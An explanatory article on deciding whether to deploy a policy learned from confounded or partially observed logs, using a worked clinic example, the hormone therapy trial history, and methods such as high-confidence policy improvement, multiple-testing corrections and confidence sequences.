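# When to Deploy and When to Withhold a Policy Learned from Confounded or Partially Observed Data

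## The decision and why more data may not settle it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform from records made while a different rule was in force. Clinics, employment agencies, schools and online retailers all hold such records, and analysts use them because experiments are expensive and sometimes unethical. The result usually helps an organisation decide whether to adopt a new rule learned from its records or keep its current one.

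For each case the records, or logs, hold some features of the situation, the action somebody took and the outcome that followed. A policy is a rule that turns features into an action, or into probabilities over several actions. The *behaviour policy*, written μ, is the rule or the people whose choices produced the logs. It need not exist on paper; in a clinic it is simply what the clinicians did, and unless something changes they will go on doing it. The *candidate policy*, π, is the proposed replacement. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if the whole population followed it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, write it as

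V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ],

where X stands for the recorded features, π(a | X) for the probability that the policy picks action a, and Y(a), the potential outcome, for what would happen to the case under action a. Each case in the logs reveals only one potential outcome, the one that belongs to the action taken. Kallus and Zhou count outcomes as losses, so that lower is better. Outcomes below are rewards, and higher is better.

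The *baseline* is the policy that the candidate has to beat, usually μ itself. The *gain* is V(π) minus the baseline's value. An organisation has reason to deploy the candidate if the gain is positive, or if it exceeds a margin large enough to justify the trouble and risk of switching.

### Which value the logs reveal

A practical advantage of comparing with μ is that the average logged outcome estimates V(μ) directly, because everyone in the logs received the action that μ chose. The analyst does not need to model how those actions were chosen, and unrecorded reasons for the choices do not bias the estimate. However, outcomes must not be missing selectively from the logs, and the people the policy will serve next must resemble the people in the logs.

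The candidate policy has no observed average outcome, because nobody followed it. The analyst has to estimate its value from cases in which the behaviour policy happened to take the action the candidate would have taken, and make assumptions about the rest. For this reason, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) computes a lower bound only for the candidate and compares it with the behaviour policy's performance or a known safety threshold.

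When the baseline is any policy other than the behaviour policy, such as "treat nobody", the logs give no average for either side of the comparison, so the analyst must bound both. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a general baseline by comparing the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case. Its experiment on data from a stroke trial measures improvement over a fully randomised policy. The paper's stated reason is that no other baseline keeps an identifiable value under confounding, but the behaviour policy's value is also identifiable, as the plain average of the logs.

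### One set of logs, two worlds

Suppose a clinic has logs on 10,000 patients. Of the 4,000 patients its clinicians treated, 2,400 (60%) recovered. Of the 6,000 they left untreated, 3,000 (50%) recovered. If a recovery scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the value of current practice is 5,400 / 10,000 = 0.54. The candidate policy is to treat everyone.

The standard estimate of the candidate's value reweights the logs. The *propensity* is the probability that the behaviour policy chose the logged action given the stated information, which is 0.4 for treatment here. The *importance weight* is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, and each untreated patient gets a weight of zero because the candidate always treats. The 2,400 recoveries under treatment then count as 6,000 out of 10,000, so "treat everyone"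 has an estimated value of 0.60, an apparent gain of 0.06.

Whether that figure is right depends on the 6,000 untreated patients. Let q be the share of them who would have recovered under treatment, a number the logs do not contain. The candidate's value is then 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × q, and its gain over current practice is 0.6 × (q − 0.50). The candidate is therefore better than current practice if q is above one half and worse if q is below it.

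| | World A: treatment as good as random | World B: clinicians recognised whom treatment helps |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who recovered (logged) | 60% | 60% |
| Untreated patients who recovered (logged) | 50% | 50% |
| Untreated patients who would have recovered if treated (q, not logged) | 60% | 30% |
| Value of current practice | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Value of "treat everyone" | 0.60 | 0.42 |
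| Gain | +0.06 | −0.12 |

In World A the clinicians in effect chose whom to treat by tossing a biased coin. The untreated patients resemble the treated ones in every way that affects recovery, so 60% of them would also have recovered on the drug, and the reweighted estimate is correct. In World B the clinicians noticed something at the bedside, such as frailty or a likely bad reaction to the drug, and withheld treatment from patients it would have harmed. Only 30% of the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, whereas 50% recovered without it.

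Reweighting gives the wrong answer in World B because it uses a propensity of 0.4 for all 10,000 patients, although clinicians were more likely to treat those who would benefit. They treated 2,400 (57%) of the 4,200 patients who would recover if treated, but only 1,600 (28%) of the 5,800 who would not. Each treated patient who recovered should therefore have a weight of 4,200 / 2,400 = 1.75 instead of 2.5, which would give the true total of 4,200 recoveries. An analyst who had only the logs could not compute that weight, because it depends on how the untreated patients would have responded to treatment.

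An *unobserved confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that such factors can create associations between actions and rewards that do not reflect the effect of the action. World B is a case that Kallus and Zhou describe, in which a drug can look effective for everybody because doctors give it only to those who benefit most. They also describe the opposite error, in which a drug looks worse than it is because doctors reserve it for the sickest patients. In the clinic, this would happen if the untreated patients were healthier to begin with. If 80% of them would have recovered on the drug, "treat everyone" would reach 0.72, and an organisation that refused the candidate out of caution would forgo a gain of 0.18.

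### Sampling error and partial identification

Two different kinds of uncertainty attach to the figure of +0.06, and only one of them responds to a larger dataset.

*Sampling error* arises because the 10,000 patients are a sample from a larger population. If treatment was as good as random, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.048 to 0.072. With a million patients from the same clinic, the interval would be a tenth as wide, roughly 0.059 to 0.061. The extra 990,000 records make the estimate more precise in World A, but in World B, where the true gain is −0.12, they narrow the interval around the wrong number. Someone who treats a narrow interval as strong evidence would become more confident in the wrong estimate as the data grew.

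Under *partial identification*, even unlimited data of the given kind can only narrow a quantity to an interval. If we assume nothing about how the clinicians chose, q can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The value of "treat everyone" then lies between 0.24 and 0.84, and its gain over current practice lies between −0.30 and +0.30. Sampling error adds less than 0.01 at either end. A *value interval* is the range of policy values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, with sampling error added. A hundredfold increase in the number of patients would remove nearly all of the sampling error but leave the other 0.60 of the interval's width unchanged.

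Comparing "treat everyone" with "treat nobody", rather than with the policy that produced the logs, increases the width of the interval for the gain from 0.60 to 1.00. The analyst now also needs r, the share of the 4,000 treated patients who would have recovered untreated. The gain becomes 0.6q − 0.4r − 0.06. With q and r both unknown, it can lie anywhere from −0.46 to +0.54.

The clinic illustrates a general result. Confounded data cannot identify a policy's value as a single number, so *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims for the tightest bounds that the data and the assumptions allow. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea of many worlds. They consider every joint distribution of recorded features, hidden factors, actions and potential outcomes that reproduces the distribution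 of the logs, and they evaluate a policy by its worst case among them. To keep the worst case informative, they exclude distributions in which the hidden factors shift the odds of treatment by more than a chosen amount, the sensitivity parameter (often written Γ). Kallus and Zhou, in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, the journal version of their earlier work, note that the ambiguity such a model introduces does not vanish as data accumulate.

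### Coverage, confounding and partial observation

Logged data can be inadequate for evaluating a candidate policy in several ways, which the literature sometimes conflates. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes a mismatch between the logged policy and the new one from confounding by unrecorded factors. This distinction matters in practice because an analyst can detect the mismatch, but not the confounding, by inspecting the logs.

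*Coverage* is how well the logs contain the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 patients were over 80 and that clinicians never treated anybody of that age, but chose whom to treat among the other 9,500 effectively at random. The value of "treat everyone" is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, plus between 0 and 0.05 from the oldest patients. The gain over current practice lies between +0.03 and +0.08. Its exact size is unknown, but it is positive across the whole range, so the missing data does not prevent a decision. If a third of the patients had been over 80, it might well have done.

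An analyst can find such a hole by counting how often the clinicians treated each kind of patient. More logs will slowly fill the hole if the clinicians rarely treated very old patients, but not if they never did. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard measure, a concentrability coefficient, which grows as the logs cover less of what the target policy would encounter. A larger coefficient means that more samples are required. If it is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, such as the one in the example that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Where coverage is poor, Steier advises analysts to report intervals and not to deploy the policy until they have more data.

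Hidden confounding leaves no visible gap in the data. World B has plenty of treated and untreated patients, and their recorded features look unremarkable. Kallus and Zhou call the assumption of no hidden confounding fundamentally unverifiable, because the outcomes under the actions not taken never appear in the data. The problem also arises outside medicine. In an example from Jin and colleagues, safety inspectors tend to visit workplaces with past accidents or informal complaints, which may reflect weak management that no database records and that also causes injuries. A rule learned from inspection records may therefore send inspectors to the wrong sites. In online advertising, customers who search for a shop may have intended to buy there anyway. Kallus and Zhou cite a randomised trial at eBay which showed that observational studies had overestimated the effect of search advertisements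 because they lacked information on such intent and loyalty.

*Partial observation* is the broader condition in which the log records, or the decision-maker sees, only part of the situation. It need not bias the estimate by itself. If a genetic variant affects recovery but nobody at the clinic ever tested for it, the variant could not have influenced who received treatment, so the estimate of 0.60 for "treat everyone" stands. The clinic loses only the chance to tailor treatment to the variant. Partial observation can bias the estimate when the people who made the logged decisions could see what the log omits. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) models this case with a state divided into an observed part x and an unobserved part u. The behaviour policy depends on both, while the policy under evaluation can use only x. When decisions come in sequence,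 u can also carry over from one step to the next, which makes evaluation harder.

The candidate has a second drawback in World B. The clinicians' judgement raised the recovery rate to 0.54, whereas indiscriminate treatment would have given 0.42. A policy based only on x cannot use that judgement, even if the analyst knows every value exactly.

How an organisation should respond to thin evidence depends on what the evidence lacks. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) lists four options: collecting a larger observational dataset, collecting more features of the same individuals, running a randomised controlled trial, or giving up on data-driven decisions. Data on more patients reduces sampling error and may repair thin coverage. If the problem is confounding, a clinic would do better to record why its clinicians treat the patients they do, or to randomise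 some of those choices.

Bastani and colleagues also allow a learning procedure to abstain. They require a valid procedure to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, either a correct answer or a special symbol that means no answer. They assume that the behaviour policy is known, so a procedure in their setting abstains only when it has too little data, but the idea also applies to confounded logs. To *abstain* is to keep the baseline and record the question as unresolved. This differs from concluding that the candidate is worse, which the clinic's logs support no more than the opposite conclusion.

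### Hormone therapy and the Women's Health Initiative

The standard historical example is hormone replacement therapy. Doctors prescribed it for hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause, which it relieves, but many also came to expect it to protect against heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. It also cites a 1998 meta-analysis of the observational studies, in which women who took estrogen combined with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84). The behaviour policy was whatever women and their doctors had decided, and the candidate policy was to give the hormones to healthy postmenopausal women as prevention.

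The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, put that candidate to a randomised test. Between 1993 and 1998 it enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 with an intact uterus and assigned 8,506 to the combined hormones and 8,102 to placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), the trial's own report, states that the designers had relied in part on observational studies that suggested a 40% to 50% reduction in coronary risk. The trial instead found more coronary heart disease on hormones, with 37 cases per 10,000 women each year compared with 30 on placebo, a hazard ratio (the ratio of the two event rates over time) of 1.29. The nominal 95% interval was 1.02 to 1.63. Adjusting for the trial's repeated interim analyses widened it to 0.85 to 1.97, so the evidence of harm to the heart was less than firm, but even the wider interval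 excludes a 40% reduction.

According to the trial's report, the independent monitoring board recommended stopping the hormone arm at the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of a planned 8.5. The test statistic for invasive breast cancer had reached −3.19, past the stopping boundary of −2.32. A global index, which counted the first serious event of any of several kinds, also pointed towards overall harm. The adverse cardiovascular results persisted but were still within their boundaries. The board judged that the breast cancer harm, together with some increase in heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the lung, outweighed the benefit of fewer fractures and possibly fewer colon cancers. Overall mortality did not differ between the groups. Kallus and Zhou, who later used the programme's data to test a policy-learning method, write instead that the arm had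 to stop because of elevated coronary heart disease.

One explanation for why the observational studies were so far off is hidden confounding, as in World B but with a different mechanism. Women who chose hormones may also have exercised more and eaten better, habits that protect the heart but were not recorded. Kallus and Zhou call this healthy user bias and present the case mainly as a lesson about it.

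Later re-analyses attributed much of the discrepancy to timing. The commentary *Point*, on whether epidemiologists should follow people only from their first exposure, explains that the observational studies began with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period in which the risk of a heart attack is raised. The trial followed women from the start of treatment. Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, compared the trial with 53,054 women in the programme's own observational study. After adjustment for age alone, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and venous clots were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. Once the researchers also controlled for time since starting the hormones and for other confounding, the two sets of estimates were rather similar, though some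 difference remained for stroke. They made both corrections together, so the agreement does not show how much each contributed.

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed a separate cohort, the Nurses' Health Study, as if it were a sequence of trials comparing women who started hormones with women who did not. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the gap between the cohort and the trial. The individual estimates are imprecise (the interval for the first two years runs from 0.92 to 2.20). In the trial's own report, the trend over time for heart disease was not statistically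 significant, although the hazard ratio for the first year was 1.78.

If the timing account is right, the original studies failed less from hidden confounding than from poor coverage. The candidate policy was to start women on hormones, but the data came mostly from women who had started long before. Analysts could fix this with existing records, provided those gave the starting date. An earlier, smaller trial in women who already had heart disease had found an apparent rise in risk during the first year. Some investigators went back to their observational data only after that trial, and they detected the same early rise in women with heart disease but not in ostensibly healthy women.

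Age at the start of treatment is now part of the medical advice. A 2025 analysis of 20 years of data from the hormone trials, described in Mass General Brigham's *Hormone Therapy Found Safe for the Hearts of Women Below Age 60*, found no increase in cardiovascular risk among women who began treatment at 50 to 59 and a substantial increase among those over 70. The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that the idea that timing matters rests largely on subgroup analyses. These are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison of the whole groups, but they do suggest that the gain from giving hormones to postmenopausal women varies with the age at which they start, and that a policy restricted to younger women with symptoms needs its own evaluation.

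## Testing for improvement when nothing relevant is hidden

This section assumes that the recorded features account for everything that influenced both the logged actions and the outcomes, as in World A. If the logs also cover the candidate's actions, only sampling error remains. Websites and other software systems can meet these conditions by choosing some of their actions at random and recording the probability of each choice. A clinic has to assume that the conditions hold and estimate the propensities from its logs.

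### Estimating the gain directly

Consider all the patients who share the recorded features x. The behaviour policy gives action a to a share μ(a | x) of them, and each of those patients carries the weight π(a | x) / μ(a | x). Multiplying the share by the weight leaves π(a | x), the share that would receive a under the candidate. If W is the importance weight and R the logged outcome, the weighted average E[W · R] therefore equals V(π). This holds if the patients who received a respond to it, on average, as the other patients with the same features would have done, and if μ(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is. Since the plain average E[R] equals V(μ),

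gain = E[W · R] − E[R] = E[(W − 1) · R].

The analyst averages (W − 1)R over all cases. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, build their test for replacing a policy on this quantity. In the clinic, a treated patient who recovered contributes 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, an untreated patient who recovered contributes −1, and everyone else contributes zero. The total is 3,600 − 3,000 = 600, or 0.06 per patient. The standard error is 0.0091, so the one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.0091, or about 0.045.

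An analyst could instead compute a separate 95% interval for each policy, which gives 0.579 to 0.621 for "treat everyone" and 0.530 to 0.550 for current practice. The intervals do not overlap, but the gap between them supports a gain of only 0.029. That figure assumes the first estimate is too high and the second too low, each by its full margin of error, although both come from the same patients. A sample with many easily cured patients raises both estimates, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part of the error. Where the candidate chooses actions with the same probabilities as current practice, W is 1 and the case contributes zero to the difference. A candidate that changes the treatment of only a few patients is therefore easy to compare with current practice, even if the value of each policy is uncertain.

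For a baseline other than the behaviour policy, the baseline's importance weight replaces the 1. With "treat nobody" as the baseline, the estimated gain is 0.10.

The weighted average still contains some avoidable noise. Suppose the clinicians treat each patient with probability 0.4 and happen to treat 4,100 of them instead of 4,000, with the same recovery rates as before. The estimated gain rises from 0.060 to 0.074, although nothing about the drug has changed. An analyst can remove most of this noise with a model f(X, a) that predicts the outcome of each action, by averaging

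f_π(X) + W · (R − f(X, A)) − R,

where A is the logged action and f_π(X) is the predicted outcome under the candidate. The weights now multiply only the prediction errors. If the clinic predicts a 60% chance of recovery for any treated patient, the standard error falls to 0.0061 and the lower limit rises to +0.050. Estimating the propensity from the share of patients actually treated has the same effect in this example.

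| Method | Guaranteed gain with 10,000 patients | Patients needed for the limit to reach zero, if the estimates stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate intervals | +0.029 | about 2,600 |
| Average of (W − 1)R | +0.045 | about 630 |
| Average of (W − 1)R, with outcome predictions | +0.050 | about 280 |

Combining a model's predictions with weights protects against a bad model, but it adds some noise that is unnecessary when the model is good. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) compared the combined estimate with predictions alone in simulations of software agents that choose among tools. When conditions had shifted since the training data was collected, predictions alone missed a policy's true value by 0.095 on average, and the combined estimate missed it by 0.023. In a setting with linear models, predictions alone did better, with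 an error of 0.014 against 0.027.

The clinic's figures would all be the same in World B, so a lower limit of +0.05 justifies deployment only if nothing relevant is hidden.

### High-confidence policy improvement

The limit of +0.050 is valid if the clinic settled on "treat everyone" before it looked at the data, for instance because a guideline recommended it. More often an analyst searches the logs for a promising rule, and the winner of such a search usually owes part of its apparent success to luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this by testing the winner on data that played no part in the search:

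1. Choose a performance floor and an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5%.
2. Put a fifth of the logs into a training set and reserve the rest as a test set.
3. Search the training set for a single candidate. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the test, take the one with the best predicted performance. If none seems likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted lower limit.
4. Compute the candidate's lower confidence limit on the test set, once. Return the candidate if the limit reaches the floor, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

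The procedure guarantees that the probability of returning a policy below the floor is at most δ. When logs are few, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the current one, using cross-validation to choose the proportion. In an equal mix, an action that the current policy takes 40% of the time will have a probability between 20% and 70%.

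In the published version, the user supplies the floor as a fixed number. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the current policy's performance, ignoring the sampling error in that estimate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead computes the lower limit for the difference between the candidate and the baseline, so the floor becomes zero, and keeps the baseline if the candidate fails. If the clinic had found "treat everyone" by searching 2,000 of its records, the remaining 8,000 would give a lower limit of about +0.049. Splitting the records barely weakens the test because the gain is large compared with the noise.

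Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the lower limit. A concentration inequality is valid for any distribution of bounded outcomes and any sample size, but gives a low limit. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed. A bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from 2,000 random resamples of the logs. The researchers tested the methods on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, which importance weights often produce, and allowed the limit to exceed the true mean in 5% of trials. With the concentration inequality, it never did so in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. For the clinic's 8,000 test records, the lower limit of the average of (W − 1)R is about +0.03 using a common concentration inequality (the empirical Bernstein bound) and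 +0.043 using the normal approximation.

The researchers tested the procedure on two simulated control problems and on a marketing problem that used data from a Fortune 20 company to target advertisements. In Mountain Car, one of the simulations, the concentration inequality allowed an improvement after 900 recorded runs, or 400 with the mixing. With 5,000 runs, all three methods moved directly to an optimal policy. The researchers also tested a version that repeats the procedure as new runs come in. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two problems, far below the permitted 5%. Thomas and colleagues warn that these guarantees are only approximate if the future does not resemble the period in which the logs were collected.

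### Correcting for many candidates

*CSPI-MT* (2024) considers policies that change the treatment of everyone above some cutoff, and looks for a better cutoff than the current one. If an organisation tests only the cutoff that looks best in the training data, that cutoff often fails when effects are small compared with the noise. The organisation then changes nothing, even if another cutoff would have passed.

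Testing several candidates on the same data requires a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. With two candidates and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach 10%. In simulations from *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026), a rule that did not correct for search and tuning gave false certificates about 10% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%.

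The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of candidates. *Policy Learning with Abstention* applies it to the lower limits for the gain. The analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate for one candidate, 2.58 for ten candidates and 4.15 for 3,000. Even with 3,000 candidates, the clinic's lower limit would still be positive, at about +0.035. But the number of logs needed to confirm a given gain grows with the square of the multiplier, so a search over 3,000 candidates requires about six times as many logs as a test of one.

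Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the candidates resemble each other. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates tend to err together, and ten such tests amount to far fewer than ten separate chances of a mistake. *CSPI-MT* therefore uses simultaneous lower limits. An analyst can find the multiplier for such limits by simulating random errors with the same correlations as the estimates and choosing the smallest multiplier that covers all the errors in 95% of the simulations.

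*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole dataset for both search and test without correcting for every candidate. Its algorithm adds random noise to each candidate's lower limit and to the threshold, then shortlists the candidates that still pass, up to a set number. The noise, a technique from research on data privacy, limits how much any single record can affect the shortlist. The shortlist therefore cannot closely fit chance patterns in the data, so the analyst can test it on the same records at a slightly stricter error rate. In the paper's experiments, the shortlist held at most ten policies. By the paper's formula, a 10% error rate then shrinks to about 8%, which the algorithm divides among ten policies instead of several thousand. It returns the best policy that passes, or the baseline if none does.

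Cho and colleagues tried this on a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. They had 2,949 candidate policies and wanted to raise user retention without increasing messaging costs by more than half. They drew repeated samples from about 13,000 records that they had not used to design the candidates. With samples of 12,000 and limits valid at any sample size, their method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulations. They compared it with Bonferroni's correction and several ways of splitting the data, the best of which found one in 34%. None of these methods approved an unsafe policy at that sample size.

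The method's advantage is specific to weak effects and long lists of candidates. In the paper's synthetic examples, where the effects were larger relative to the noise, it replaced the baseline in about 20% of simulations, compared with 54% to 63% for Bonferroni's correction and 47% to 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for the search. An organisation with clear effects or a short list of candidates can use the simpler methods.

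Language models can also write the candidate policies. In *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes inventory policies as code, and the system uses one only if a confidence limit shows that it beats a reference policy chosen beforehand. The method needs no importance weights, because one can calculate what any ordering rule would have cost from a complete record of past demand. Its theory assumes that the confidence limits remain valid while the search adapts to earlier results, which is the problem that the corrections above address.

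### Checking as the data arrive

An analyst whose candidate policy narrowly fails will want to collect more data and test again. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) notes that this makes the final sample size depend on earlier results, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Repeating high-confidence policy improvement also raises the risk of a wrong approval. The original paper put the chance of at least one wrong approval in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. At an error rate of 5% per round, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

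A *confidence sequence* lets the analyst check the result after every new case and stop whenever it is clear. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true gain. An ordinary 95% interval provides that probability only at one sample size fixed in advance.

Karampatziakis and colleagues construct such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value v of the gain. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each new case multiplies it by

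1 + λ₁(W − 1) + λ₂(WR − R − v).

The gambler sets the stakes λ₁ and λ₂ using past cases only, and keeps them small enough that the wealth can never fall below zero. If the true gain is v, both brackets average zero and the game is fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The analyst rejects every v for which the wealth has passed 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence. Any betting strategy gives a valid sequence, but a good one lets the analyst reject wrong values sooner.

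In the clinic, with v = 0, λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.07, each treated patient who recovers multiplies the wealth by 1.105, and each untreated patient who recovers multiplies it by 0.93. At the clinic's recovery rates, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 1,400 patients. A single test at a fixed sample size could detect the same gain, with even odds, after about 630. Testing with the wealth takes more patients because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

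Under this rule, the organisation deploys the candidate once the confidence sequence excludes every negative gain, discards it once the sequence excludes every positive one, and otherwise keeps collecting data under the current policy. Karampatziakis and colleagues tested this with two classifiers of handwritten digits, where the candidate was better by about 0.17. At a 1% error rate, the sequence established the improvement after 657 logged cases. An experiment that ran both policies side by side needed 440 cases, split equally between them. The experiment needed fewer cases because it required no weights, but it used the candidate for half of them before anyone knew whether it was better. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences to choose the best policy in a set, including when the logging policy changes in response to earlier results.

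### Coverage checks

Importance weights can produce a precise-looking estimate that rests on very few people. Three diagnostics reveal this before the analyst runs the test.

The *effective sample size*, (ΣW)² / ΣW², approximates how many cases drawn under the candidate would be as informative as the weighted logs. For "treat everyone" it is 4,000, the number of treated patients. If 500 of the 10,000 patients were over 80 and the clinicians treated only ten of those, each of the ten would have a weight of 50. The estimate would then depend heavily on how those ten fared, and the effective sample size would fall by roughly half.

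The *largest weights* show where the problem lies. In this example the maximum is 50, but the 99th percentile is still 2.5 because the ten patients make up only 0.1% of the logs, so an analyst who checked only the percentile would miss them. If the clinicians had treated nobody over 80, even the maximum would look harmless, because the logs would contain no treated patients like those the candidate would newly treat. The average weight would then reveal the problem, since it would be 0.95 instead of 1.

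*Leverage* matters when the analyst also uses a regression to predict outcomes. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the prediction for a case depends on that case's own outcome. A value near 1 means the logs contain almost no similar cases.

Steier combines the three checks into a single test that an offline policy should pass before anyone considers deploying it. In his example, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid for 30 steps, and the logs contain 5,000 episodes in which it moved at random. The candidate policy fails all three checks. The analyst then collects 200 more episodes with the candidate, plus some random exploration in the poorly covered regions, and the candidate passes.

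| Check | Threshold | With 5,000 random episodes | With 200 targeted episodes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effective sample size at any step | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The example is an illustration, and the survey includes no code or data for reproducing it. It rightly suggests that a few well-chosen episodes can be more useful than thousands of random ones. However, collecting the 200 episodes meant running a policy that had just failed the gate. This is harmless on a simulated grid, but in a clinic it would amount to a trial on patients.

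Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults and recommends stricter ones for higher stakes. Data that pass them can still be too imprecise to establish an improvement. With an effective sample size of 200, the standard error of a recovery rate is about 0.035, so an estimated gain of 0.06 would be only about 1.7 standard errors above zero. The thresholds also would not detect the confounding in World B, where the effective sample size is 4,000 and no weight exceeds 2.5.

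After the coverage gate, Steier requires a certificate that bounds how far the candidate policy falls short of the best possible one. In the grid example, the candidate passes because its certified shortfall is at most 0.12, within the tolerance of 0.15. But a candidate can pass and still be worse than the current policy. If the best possible policy is worth 0.80, the certificate guarantees only that the candidate is worth at least 0.68, so a current policy worth 0.75 could be better. An organisation deciding whether to switch therefore also needs the lower limit on the gain over its current policy.

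### Actions that never appear in the logs

Li gives an exact expression for the uncertainty that remains when the behaviour policy never takes some actions, even if it chooses among the others at random. If outcomes lie between l and u, the interval for the difference between two policies has width

(u − l) · E[ Σ |π(a | X) − π₀(a | X)| ],

where π₀ is the baseline and the sum covers only the actions that the logging policy never takes in situation X. In the version of the clinic where nobody over 80 received treatment, the two policies differ completely on 5% of patients and outcomes run from 0 to 1, so the width is 0.05. This matches the interval from +0.03 to +0.08 found earlier. With sampling error added, the lower limit is about +0.02, and "treat everyone" still passes.

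The formula also implies that if both policies would take an unlogged action equally often, its unknown outcome cancels from the comparison. The analyst can then determine the gain without knowing the value of either policy. This can happen only when the baseline differs from the behaviour policy, which produced the logs and so by definition never takes an unlogged action.

Li tested this on a task that language-model agents face constantly, choosing which software function, if any, to call in response to a request. The test used 1,930 requests from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A correct call scored 1, a wrong call −1 and no call 0. The benchmark gives the right answer for every request, but Li showed the learner only the result of one randomly chosen action per request and the exact probability of choosing it, so hidden confounding was impossible. The baseline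 picked functions by matching words in the request to their descriptions. Li ran three versions of the task on five splits of the data, 15 runs in all. In one version, a quarter of the functions never appeared in the logs.

In the five runs with missing functions, the values of the baseline and the learned selector were both unidentifiable, and the interval for the gain had an average width of 0.13. The seemingly cautious step of replacing every unlogged choice with "no call" increased that width to 0.21, because the policies then differed in places where they had agreed. The width fell to zero when the baseline's choice was kept wherever the policies disagreed and the logs lacked one of their actions.

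Sampling error remained, and the lower limit for the gain never rose above zero, so Li's procedure certified no upgrade in any of the 15 runs. Yet on the full benchmark answers, in the version without missing functions, the best learned selector reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, against 69% for the baseline. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to requests that need a function and requests that do not. The procedure probably failed because it had too little data for such a cautious bound. Each test set held only 57 to 132 requests, and the confidence limit used a concentration inequality that depends on the possible range of the weighted errors, not their actual spread.

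### How many logs a certificate needs

Bourigault and Bourigault measured this for request routing, in which a system decides which of several language models should answer each request. Their certificate guarantees that at least a share p of requests will stay within a cost budget, but it does not compare the router's quality with that of the current one. Their main data came from RouterBench, a benchmark with 36,481 prompts and five models. They fixed 32 candidate routers in advance, simulated logs in which the system picked models at random with known probabilities, and counted the logs needed to certify a router 90% of the time at a 5% error rate.

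For p = 0.95, with all five models equally likely in the logs, the answer was 1,900 or 26,700, depending on how the analyst processed the same records. The larger number applies when the analyst estimates the share of requests within budget. Almost every request is within budget, so the estimate moves with the number of times the logging system happened to pick the candidate's model, just as the clinic's estimate moved with the number of patients treated. The smaller number applies when the analyst estimates the share over budget, because only the rare over-budget requests contribute to that estimate. An organisation that stored the within-budget totals but not the over-budget ones can recover the better estimate if it also kept the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares.

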